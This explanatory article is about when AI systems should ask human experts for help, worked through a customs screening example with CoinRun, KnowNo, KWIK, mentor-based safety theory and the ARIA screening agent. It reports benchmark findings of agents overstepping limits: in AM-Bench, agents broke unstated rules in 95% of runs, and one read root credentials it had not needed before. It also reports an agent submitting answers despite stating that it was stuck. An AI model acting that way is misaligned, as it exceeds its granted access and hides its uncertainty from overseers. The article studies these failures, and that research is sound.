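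The missed cases are also hard to find afterwards. The system refers all 380 false alarms to an expert, but the 50 false fits are among 9,170 cases that nobody has looked at. An expert who checked those at random would find one false fit in every 183 cases, which would take about 37 hours. The false fits are also likely to be the new cases that most resemble familiar ones, so an expert who only glanced at them might miss them too.

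### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows how several of these signals can fail together. It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, but could be anywhere in the test. Agents trained this way tend to ignore the coin and keep running right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means the agent has learned a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it later.

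Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help at any moment, and when it did, an expert chose its next move. To keep the experiment manageable, they used as the expert a second program trained with the coin in varying places. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

They started with five signals computed from the agent's preferences among its possible moves. Two used the probabilities of the likeliest move and of the move it actually picked, two used the raw scores behind those probabilities, and one used entropy. They set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its confidence fell within the lowest fifth of the values recorded during training. With any of the five signals, the agent reached the coin more often than without help, and no signal was significantly better than the others.

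However, the agent timed its requests poorly. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

The researchers then tried a separate detector, Deep-SVDD, which learns to enclose familiar inputs in the smallest possible sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. One version used the image on the screen and another used the agent's internal representation of it. Both did better than the five confidence signals, though the screen version only barely. But neither clearly beat an agent that asked at random moments, which significantly outperformed all five confidence signals. This is probably because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake.

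To find out what information the signals lacked, Trinh and colleagues trained two more asking policies directly on the test levels, which a designer could not do in practice. The policy given the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal state asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of the time) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. This suggests that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. Running right had always been enough in training, so the agent did not need to learn what a coin was.

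An agent can therefore be confident while pursuing the wrong goal. Its confidence reflects how sure it is about the next move towards whatever goal it has learned, and the CoinRun agent could easily decide how to run right. Similarly, if every shipment that experts held during training came from one port, the screening system might learn to hold shipments from that port. It would then release a dangerous shipment from anywhere else without reporting any uncertainty.

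This was a small agent in a single game, and large language models represent far more of what they are given. Internal state can also sometimes be useful. In *Ask4Help*, Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to read the internal state of a simulated household robot and decide when an expert should take over. They penalised the program heavily when the robot failed and lightly when it called in the expert. The robot's success at finding objects rose from 52% to 86%, with the expert making 13% of the moves.

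The difference is that this program learned from the robot's failures in rooms where the robot had not trained. The two policies trained on the CoinRun test levels had the same advantage, and both far outperformed random asking, even though one had no information about coins. Examples of past failures can thus make a weak signal useful, but they help less with new kinds of cases.

### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

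Most recent tests of language-model agents remove information from a task and record whether the agent asks for it. This is similar to facing a new case, because the agent has to notice that what it already has is not enough. The two are not quite the same, since the agent might know how to do the task once it has the missing fact.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied the missing fact only if the question was about one of the gaps. In the table below, a task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

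| Model and task | Gaps the agent asked about | Questions that were irrelevant | Passed with all facts supplied | Passed when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 44.7% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 45.7% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 64.4% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 45.7% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
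| **Programming** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 43.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 47.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 52.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

In programming, every model missed more than 60% of the gaps, and between 44% and 74% of the questions were irrelevant. The pass rates look even worse, partly because an agent had to close every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of closing each of four gaps would close all four in only about 14% of attempts, if the chances were independent. The count of irrelevant questions may also be too high, since it includes sensible questions about anything other than the planted gaps.

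The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, its reasoning included a statement that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. Self-questioning had produced the right signal in those cases, and a designer could have the surrounding software turn that signal into a help request.

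*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, and varied the kind of information that was missing. When a task did not state its goal, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs. When it left out a constraint, such as which data the agent was allowed to open, they asked in only 4.9%. Agents missing a constraint finished the work about as often as those with full instructions (77.5% against 77.0%), but broke the unstated rule in 95% of runs. In one case, an agent creating a storage bucket read a packet of root credentials that it had left alone when the instructions were complete.

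It may be unfair to expect an agent to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. But the same pattern appeared in CoinRun, where the agent asked after it had run into a wall. Agents seem to ask when they cannot proceed, and a stored solution that wrongly appears to fit lets them continue without asking.

Needless questions appear to have been less common in this test. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked and still succeeded probably did not need the answer. This happened in 0% to 16% of the runs where agents asked questions, depending on what was missing.

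The software around the model also greatly affected how often agents asked. With one program, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with another program, OpenClaw. An assessor therefore needs to test the whole system, since results for the model alone may not apply to it.

Agents also differ in when they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions for each of three models on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came, on average, 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. This may not be too late, because some gaps only become visible once the work has started. In *HiL-Bench*,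 Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description.

Agents do much better when someone tells them to ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, instructed nine models to question a simulated client before writing any software, and then tested how well they understood what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on that test, and 67 of its 100 finished programs passed. The tasks differ from those in the other studies, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that deciding whether to ask is a large part of the difficulty, though probably not all of it. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) finds that even advanced models ask poor questions about ambiguous programming problems, and that being better at writing code does not make them better at asking. The desk also cannot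 use the same remedy, because its system has to avoid asking about familiar cases.

Training can improve a model's decisions about when to ask. *HiL-Bench* trained a smaller model with a reward for each question about missing information and a penalty for each question that was not. The model got better at asking, and a version trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a trained model that matched GPT-5's success on incomplete programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

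The agent *CLEAT* (2026) shows that such training needs to improve considerably before it suits a job like the desk's. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. The combined figure is lower, so it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear ones. At the screening desk, a system with those rates would query 428 of the 500 new cases and more than 1,500 of the familiar ones.

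## Setting how often the system asks

Whichever signal a system uses to detect new cases, its designer has to decide how strong the signal must be before the system asks an expert. One way is to compare the time the expert would spend answering with the harm from the error the question might prevent.

### The cost rule

If a system acts alone, the expected cost is the probability that it is wrong, *p*, times the cost of an error. If it asks, the cost is the expert's time. It should therefore ask whenever

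*p* × cost of an error > cost of asking,

or, put another way, whenever *p* is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error.

In a hypothetical example, an expert at the screening desk costs $60 an hour, so a 12-minute question costs $12, and a wrong decision costs $600 on average. The threshold is then 12/600, or 2%. If a case has a 10% chance of error, acting alone has an expected cost of $60, so the system should ask. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected cost is $3, so the system should not ask.

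The same prices can be applied to the three invented detector settings from the previous section.

| Threshold | Help requests | Cost of asking | New cases missed | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 445 | $5,340 | 150 | $90,000 | $95,340 |
| Middle | 830 | $9,960 | 50 | $30,000 | $39,960 |
| Low | 1,915 | $22,980 | 10 | $6,000 | $28,980 |
| Ask about everything | 10,000 | $120,000 | 0 | $0 | $120,000 |

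The low threshold is the cheapest, even though about three-quarters of its questions concern familiar cases. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 1,085 questions, of which 40 concern new cases. That is 3.7%, above the break-even rate of 2%, so the extra questions save more than they cost. Only 0.12% of the 8,085 remaining cases are new, so asking about them too would waste money. The best choice depends heavily on the cost of an error. If an error cost less than about $325, the middle threshold would be cheaper.

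This calculation assumes that the desk can buy unlimited expert time. Using the low threshold takes 383 expert hours a month, or about 2.4 full-time posts. A desk with one expert can answer only 800 questions a month. Each further question displaces another, so the desk has to weigh it against the error the displaced question would have prevented. The calculation also assumes that experts are always right. If they answer 1% of questions wrongly, asking removes only part of the risk, and the threshold rises from 2% to 3%.

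Not all errors cost $600, either. If wrongly releasing a box of T-shirts costs $100, the threshold for T-shirts is 12%. For a chemical where an error costs $60,000, it is 0.02%. A single threshold for everything will produce too many questions about T-shirts and too few about chemicals.

The rule also needs *p* to be accurate. A system's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, about 1% of the cases to which it assigns a 1% chance of error turn out wrong. If 5% of them do, errors cost the desk an expected $30 per case, when a question would have cost $12. Poor calibration is hard to detect when errors are rare. With a true error rate of 2%, an expert who checked 100 cases would find no errors 13% of the time. A language model's probabilities can also depend on things unrelated to the case. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, when choosing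 among lettered options, was biased towards D and E and against A and B.

A second weakness is that the rule treats every error as one the desk can make up for. That is reasonable when the error leads to a fine or a returned shipment, but no number of correct decisions afterwards can make up for an error that kills someone.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind the cut-off in Liang and colleagues' robot planner, uses past cases with known answers to work out how low a probability the correct answer tends to get. The probabilities do not need to be calibrated. In the small example below, an expert has marked each of nine declarations "release", "hold" or "inspect".

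1. Record the probability that the system gave to the correct ruling in each case. Suppose these were 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15.
2. Choose a target. Here the correct ruling should be among the options the system keeps at least 80% of the time.
3. Add one to the number of cases and multiply by the target, rounding up if necessary. This gives 10 × 0.80 = 8.
4. Take the eighth-highest probability on the list, 0.40, as the cut-off.
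5. For each later case, keep every ruling to which the system gives a probability of at least 0.40.

If a later case gets 0.75 for "release", 0.15 for "hold" and 0.10 for "inspect", only "release" is left and the system acts. If the scores are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, "release" and "hold" are both left, so the system asks. If they are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, no ruling is left, and a careful designer would also have the system ask.

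If the later case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, the probability that the system gives to the correct ruling in that case is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. It falls below the cut-off only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten, hence the 80%. This holds however bad the system's probabilities are. A poor model gives low probabilities to correct rulings, which lowers the cut-off, so more options remain and the system asks more often.

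Nine cases are too few in practice. The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine the desk might have drawn, and about 7% of those sets would give a cut-off that keeps the correct ruling less than 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and tightened the cut-off so that the target would hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for tasks with a single decision and four hours for longer ones. Strict targets also need more cases. A target of 98% needs at least 49, because with fewer the method has to keep every option every time.

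Under the cost rule, the desk's 2% threshold applies to each case separately, while the 98% conformal target is an average over all cases. With 10,000 cases a month, the target allows 200 failures. All 200 could be among the 500 new cases, for an error rate of 40% on those cases.

### Robots that ask when several options remain

Ren and colleagues applied this method in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model gives each letter a probability, and KnowNo discards the options whose probability is below the cut-off. The robot acts if one option remains and asks a person to choose if several remain.

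Option E matters for new cases. If none of the actions the model generated is right but E is still on the list, the person can supply another.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the target applies to the whole task. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, but the model had been told only some of them. In another, a mobile robot fetched and threw away objects in an office kitchen.

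| Test | Target | Plan was right | Task was completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | On 58% of steps, in 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo came very close to its planning targets. Its guarantee does not cover physical errors such as dropping an object, so the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly. But a person had to help in 92% of the sorting trials. Some of this help was unavoidable because the researchers had withheld information that the robot needed. A simpler method, which keeps adding the likeliest options until their raw probabilities reach a set total, achieved the same planning success with help on 72% of steps.

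KnowNo also compensated for a weaker model, as the ranking argument predicts. With GPT-3.5, which had the bias about letters, it still chose the right plan on 87% of the kitchen tasks, but it needed help on 86% of them.

Liang and colleagues later tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on household tasks that included safety hazards. It succeeded on 84.5% of them, against a target of 85%. However, it asked for help on 51.3% of the clear instructions, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong about a third of the time. A system can therefore nearly meet its overall target while often asking about the wrong cases. Liang and colleagues were comparing KnowNo with their own planner, which has the model reason about the instruction before the cut-off applies. That planner asked for help on 6.4% of the clear instructions and succeeded on 87.5% of tasks.

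They also tried their planner without a conformal cut-off, letting the model choose directly. It succeeded on 96.5% of tasks and asked no needless questions. Conformal prediction tunes the cut-off to the target, so a robot with a target success rate of 85% will tend to fail about 15% of the time even if the model could do better. However, the direct version had no guaranteed success rate and could do worse on other tasks.

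### Limiting questions as well as errors

KnowNo lets the user set the success rate but not how often the robot asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) lets the user limit both the error rate and the help rate. The method tries thousands of settings on a calibration set of 400 cases. Each setting combines a cut-off with a "temperature", which makes the model's probabilities more or less even. The robot may use only settings that pass a statistical test of whether both rates are below their limits.

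They tested this in a simulation where a robot car and a human-driven car had to cross a room through five hallways, each one car wide. The robot could ask which hallway the other driver had chosen. It needed to ask in 27% of runs, compared with 58% for KnowNo, and the two methods planned about equally well (86% and 87%). The method is designed to ask only when the answer would change what the robot does. If a robot can't tell whether a person is sorting "vegetables" or "produce", but both go in the same bin, it has no reason to ask.

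The drop in help requests was smaller when a general-purpose vision and language model had to guess how a person was sorting household objects. In that test, the robot asked for help in 87% of runs, compared with 98% for KnowNo. Improving the model's predictions reduces requests more than improving the thresholds does. When Lidard and colleagues improved the model in the hallway test, the help rate fell from 27% to 4% and then to zero, and the robot succeeded just as often.

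If both limits are tight, no setting meets both. This is useful to find out before a system goes into service. At the screening desk, a manager might want a detector that catches 90% of new cases and asks about no more than 5% of all cases. Only the high threshold in the table above meets the 5% limit, and it catches 70% of new cases. The manager has to accept more questions, accept more errors, or pay for a better detector.

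The guarantee is also looser for tasks with several steps, because a wrong action can take the robot into situations that the calibration set did not cover, as happens in ordinary imitation learning. Lidard and colleagues therefore have to add the limit on errors to the limit on help. With limits of 15% and 30%, they can prove only that the robot will need help in at most 45% of runs.

### When the new case does not resemble the old ones

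All these guarantees assume that later cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A new problem often breaks this assumption. Suppose a manufacturer adds an encryption chip to a familiar router, so it now needs an export licence. The desk's system gives "release" a probability of 0.93 and "hold" 0.04, because every earlier router was harmless. Only "release" is above the cut-off of 0.40, so the system releases the shipment without asking. The ranking argument does not apply here, because none of the nine calibration cases resembled this router.

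Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with objects and instructions that were not in its calibration set. With a target of 85%, it succeeded on 80% of them using GPT-3.5 and 85% using GPT-4, compared with 83% for both on the ordinary version of the test. With only 100 scenes, differences this small could be due to chance, so the test does not show that the guarantee broke down. But the objects were household ones, which a language model has probably read about many times. The chip in the router is a harder change, because the case looks familiar but the right answer is different.

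A designer can reduce the problem by choosing the calibration cases carefully. For example, the desk could compute its cut-off from last year's new cases alone. The system would have given the correct ruling a low probability in many of those cases, so the cut-off would be lower and the system would ask more often, including about familiar cases. But the target would then apply to new cases rather than to the average case, as long as this year's new cases resemble last year's.

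The guarantee also depends on the person who answers. Ren and colleagues assume that this person always chooses correctly when the right option is on the list. If a robot asks for help in 67% of trials and the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, the success rate could fall by up to seven percentage points. A threshold that produces more questions than people can answer carefully may therefore make the system less reliable.

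### Answering only what is certain

One branch of learning theory drops the assumption that later cases resemble earlier ones. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning called KWIK, after the title's initials. An adversary may choose the inputs in any order. For each input, the system must either give an answer that is accurate within a set margin or reply "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct answer, possibly with some noise. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The system must also keep its total number of "I don't know" replies within a limit, since otherwise it could succeed by never answering.

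Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar. One customer, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he or she is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who is who, but wants to predict which nights will have a fight. With three customers, Ann, Bob and Carla, there are six possibilities for who the instigator and the peacemaker are.

| Instigator | Peacemaker | Night 1: Ann and Bob | Night 2: Bob and Carla | Night 3: Ann alone |
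|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | No fight | No fight | Fight |
| Ann | Carla | Fight | No fight | Fight |
| Bob | Ann | No fight | Fight | No fight |
| Bob | Carla | Fight | No fight | No fight |
| Carla | Ann | No fight | Fight | No fight |
| Carla | Bob | No fight | No fight | No fight |

On night 1 the possibilities give different predictions, so the system replies "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which leaves only the two rows where Carla is the peacemaker. On night 2 both rows predict no fight, so the system predicts no fight. It can answer even though it has never observed Bob and Carla together and has not yet identified the instigator. On night 3 the two rows give different predictions, so it again replies "I don't know". There is no fight, so Bob must be the instigator, and the system never needs to ask again.

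Each "I don't know" removes at least one possibility, so a system that starts with six possibilities can give that reply at most five times. With 20 customers there are 380 possibilities and at most 379 such replies. A system that memorised the outcome for each group of customers might give that reply over a million times.

This certainty is warranted only if the correct explanation is in the table. Suppose there is no instigator or peacemaker, and Ann and Bob fight whenever they are both there. The three nights would have gone the same way, and the system would have drawn the same conclusion about Bob and Carla. When Bob next comes in alone, it will predict a fight that does not happen. When all three come in, it will predict a quiet night and there will be a fight. It will not reply "I don't know" either time, because only one row is left. The limit on "I don't know" replies applies even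 when the truth is missing from the table, but the system is no longer required to be accurate, so it can stop asking while its predictions are still wrong.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call this a major limitation in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* and study a version that relaxes it. The limitation is serious for the screening desk because the truth about a new case is often not on anybody's list.

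Complete accuracy can also be very expensive. Suppose the desk must hold a shipment only if certain features are all present, and nobody knows which of 40 possible features matter. A system that guesses "release" whenever it is unsure will learn the rule after at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK system may need to reply "I don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million. At the desk's prices, the mistakes would cost at most $24,600 and the questions more than $12 million. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) connects KWIK to the cost rule. If the learner always sees the right answer, KWIK is the special case in which an error has an infinite cost and declining to answer has a finite one.

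Disagreement among experts further raises the number of questions the system must ask, because one answer no longer settles a case. Estimating a single probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence can take 738 observations under Li, Littman and Walsh's formula, compared with one if there were no noise.

### Errors that nobody can undo

If an error is irreparable, a low average error rate is not enough. A system that is 99.9% safe at each step has a

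0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. To have a 99% chance, it would need to be about 99.999% safe at each step.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge an agent by the product of its chances of staying safe at each step. Most learning theory instead adds up the agent's losses and counts it as successful if the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can meet that standard while making 100 errors in 10,000 steps and 1,000 errors in a million. Its average has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but that is not enough if any of the errors could be fatal.

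In this model, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent never finds out how risky its actions were, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened. The goal is for the agent to be almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run, while asking on a share of steps that shrinks as runs get longer.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose asking rate falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other.

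Suppose an agent takes a million steps, asks 1,000 questions, and faces 20,000 sections. It asks no questions in at least 19,000 of those sections, so it can only guess there, and it will guess wrong on about 475,000 steps. Even if each wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 80,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.3%. Asking somewhat more often does not help, because one can always increase the number of sections in the proof. The proof applies unless the agent keeps asking on a fixed share of its steps.

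This result shows that such environments can exist, but not that customs work is one of them. Plaut and colleagues also give conditions under which asking can safely fade away. Their fairly simple algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and gives less weight to policies that disagree with the answers. It then uses these weights to pick a policy. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

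The conditions can be compared with the screening desk.

| Condition | Would it hold at the desk? |
|---|---|
| What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one | Not if similarity means similar wording, since damaged lithium batteries read almost like sound ones |
| The mentor's decisions follow some policy from a known family that is not too flexible | Possibly for a narrow class of goods with written rules |
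| The mentor's policy stays the same | Only until the regulations change |
| The mentor always answers, and is almost always safe | Only if experts have the time to think about each question |

The first condition alone is not enough, because the impossibility proof already assumes it. The second makes the difference by excluding families of policies that are too flexible. A family is too flexible if it can fit any combination of answers to any number of cases, because past answers then can't help predict the next one. For some families, the theorem also requires that inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. The third condition may be the hardest to meet, since pathologists were still adding rules to their ripple-down systems after years of use.

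On the last condition, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. Their guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent can match a mentor who is 99.9% safe per step and still have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

Even when all the conditions hold, a system's rate of asking may fall very slowly. The proven upper limit on that rate depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the limit shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the length of the run. Halving it takes a run 64 times as long with one dimension, 1,024 times as long with two, and about four trillion times as long with ten. A real system might ask much less often than the limit allows, but a designer could not cite the theorem as a reason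 to expect fewer questions next year. The theorem also doesn't address whether a system's own record justifies asking less.

The 2024 paper considers only safety, but an agent also has to be useful. The paper leaves open whether an agent can earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, answer that it can, under similar conditions. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that learns by trying can't tell beforehand which is which, but an agent with a mentor can ask.

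Some earlier theories counted an agent in Hell as a success if it then did as well as anyone can there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path, so a bad first move counts against the agent for the rest of the run. They prove that the average gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's shrinks towards zero, and so does how often the agent asks for help. Earlier results covered only worlds with a finite number of situations, where an agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many, but it still requires the agent to judge which situations are similar, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

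For the screening desk, the safer course is for the system to keep asking about the few shipments where an error could not be undone, however good its record. If 100 of the 10,000 cases a month involve goods that could kill someone, sending all of them to an expert takes 20 hours. The desk can then apply the cost rule to the rest. It would still have to rely on the exporter's declaration to identify those 100.

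## Asking the question and storing the answer

The threshold determines whether a system asks about a case. How often it has to ask again depends on what it asks and what it stores from the answer. If the screening desk's expert replies "hold" and the system stores only that, a slightly different shipment tomorrow may take the expert another 12 minutes.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, describe this process in detail for ARIA, an agent they built for the payment service TikTok Pay. Payment companies must check whether a new customer appears on a list of risky people, such as those under sanctions. A search program finds possible matches, and ARIA decides whether the applicant is the listed person. If so, the applicant usually can't open an account. ARIA learns only by changing its store, not the language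 model inside it.

### One case, from first judgement to stored rule

He and colleagues illustrate the process with a case whose details they invented or disguised. The applicant is Siti Aishah binti Hamid, a Malaysian born on 12 May 1985. The list contains an Aishah Hamid, also known as Siti Hamid, a Malaysian born in May 1985 who is a level 3 "politically exposed person", meaning that her public position calls for extra checks.

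1. **First judgement.** ARIA calls the pair a potential match, because the names overlap and the nationality, month and year agree.
2. **Self-questioning.** ARIA answers a set of questions about its evidence, its assumptions, its knowledge of the rules and similar past cases. It has a rule about shortened Malay names, but finds no clear policy on a missing day of birth.
3. **Confidence.** It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. Here it is moderate. Any rating below high leads to a help request if the budget allows one.
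4. **Choice of question.** ARIA asks about the points it was unsure of: whether this is a match, and what the current policy is on a missing day at level 3. The expert also receives the self-questioning.
5. **Answer.** The expert confirms the match and explains that at level 3 the month and year are enough if the other details strongly agree.
6. **Dated entries.** ARIA saves the case as an example and the policy as a rule. Each gets a date and the status "valid".
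7. **Search for conflicts.** ARIA retrieves entries on the same subject, and the language model compares them with the new ones. It finds a rule from January 2024 that requires an exact date of birth at level 3.
8. **Retirement.** ARIA marks the old rule "superseded" and links it to the new one, but doesn't delete it.

The old rule was in the store from the start and was still marked valid. If ARIA had found it at step 2, it could have rejected the match with high confidence without asking anyone, which would have been a false fit. The expert heard about this case only because the first search missed that rule.

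Some conflicts are less clear. In another example from the paper, a stored rule requires Chinese names to match exactly in pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. An expert then allows small variations for common names, such as "Zhang" and "Zang", if the date of birth matches exactly. This could replace the old rule or be an exception to it, so ARIA asks the expert which they meant. If the language model had wrongly assumed that the new rule replaced the old one, ARIA would have stopped requiring exact matches for rare names too. ARIA can retire a rule this way without anyone's approval. A designer could easily reduce this risk by showing the expert which old entry the new answer is about to retire.

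### How ARIA ranks competing entries

When a case arrives, ARIA gives each entry a score:

score = validity × recency × relevance.

Validity is 1 for a valid entry, 0 for a superseded one, and between 0 and 1 for one marked "potentially outdated". Relevance measures how close the entry's content is to the case. Recency is e^(−λ × age), where age is the time since a person last confirmed the entry or its status last changed, and λ sets how fast recency falls with age. ARIA then passes along either the top few entries or all those above a cut-off.

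He and colleagues do not publish λ or the middle validity weight, so this example uses invented values of 0.01 per day for λ and 0.5 for the weight. Suppose the exact-spelling rule dates from 10 April and an expert allows variations on 5 May. On 4 June, a case arrives with wording slightly closer to the older rule.

| Entry | Validity | Recency | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
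| Old rule, conflict not noticed | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Old rule, marked potentially outdated on 5 May | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Old rule, marked superseded | 0 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0 |

The new rule ranks first in every case, but the scores are close, so if ARIA misses the conflict, the model will probably receive both rules and have to choose between them.

The formula gives an old entry more influence when a new answer casts doubt on it, because marking the entry potentially outdated also resets its date. After 200 days without confirmation, an entry has a recency of 0.14. If a new answer then casts doubt on it, its validity falls to 0.5 but its recency returns to 1, so validity times recency rises from 0.14 to 0.50. Leaving the date unchanged when an entry's status gets worse would fix this.

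Weighting by recency also lowers the scores of rules that are correct but rarely needed. The desk's ruling on racehorses scores about 0.02 if no expert has confirmed it for a year, even with a relevance of 0.95. A month-old entry about racing cars with a relevance of 0.30 scores 0.22. The system might then ask about racehorses again, or apply the ruling on cars.

### What the questions achieved

He and colleagues tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in the order they had arrived. Only 156 were true matches. ARIA could ask TikTok's compliance experts 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 questions, or as many as it wanted. The comparison methods included:

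- asking about random cases;
- asking whenever a simple confidence score was low;
- filling a store with experts' answers beforehand and then leaving it unchanged;
- Reflexion, in which an agent writes down lessons from feedback on earlier attempts and consults them later, without an expert.

The paper reports percentages, which the table converts into approximate numbers of cases. All the automated methods in it used GPT-4o.

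| Method | Questions to experts | True matches missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts decide every case | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| ARIA, no limit on questions | 3,121 | 9 | 1,390 |
| ARIA | 1,000 | 17 | 2,310 |
| ARIA | 50 | 31 | 3,330 |
| Asking when confidence is low | 1,000 | 20 | 2,510 |
| Asking at random | 1,000 | 22 | 2,730 |
| Store filled beforehand | 1,000 | 26 | 2,970 |
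| Reflexion | 0 | 36 | 3,620 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 46 | 4,050 |

The results with 50 questions are the best evidence that saving answers helps. Fifty answers can directly correct at most 50 cases, but ARIA made about 730 fewer errors than GPT-4o alone. The rest of the improvement must have come from reusing the answers and from self-questioning.

Expert answers also made up for a weaker model. With 1,000 questions, ARIA on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B missed 25 matches and raised about 2,580 false ones, fewer of each than Reflexion on GPT-4o. Reflexion may have been at a disadvantage here because it needs feedback, and nothing visible happens when a screening system wrongly clears somebody.

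Full referral made no errors, but at 12 minutes a case, the experts would need about 2,370 hours for the whole set. ARIA with unlimited questions averaged 0.41 minutes a case, or about 81 hours in total.

### Errors that a bigger budget would not have fixed

With no limit on questions, ARIA still made about 1,400 errors. It did not ask about at least 8,725 cases, all of which it had rated as high confidence. If the experts' answers settled the cases it did ask about, all the errors were among these high-confidence cases, and ARIA was wrong on up to 16% of them. More expert time would not have helped, because ARIA had no further questions and did not recognise its remaining errors.

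About 90% of the people ARIA matched to a list were not the person listed. Experts could remove these false matches by deciding every case that ARIA marks as a match, about 1,540 cases. That would take at most 310 hours, still far less than full referral, but the nine missed matches would remain.

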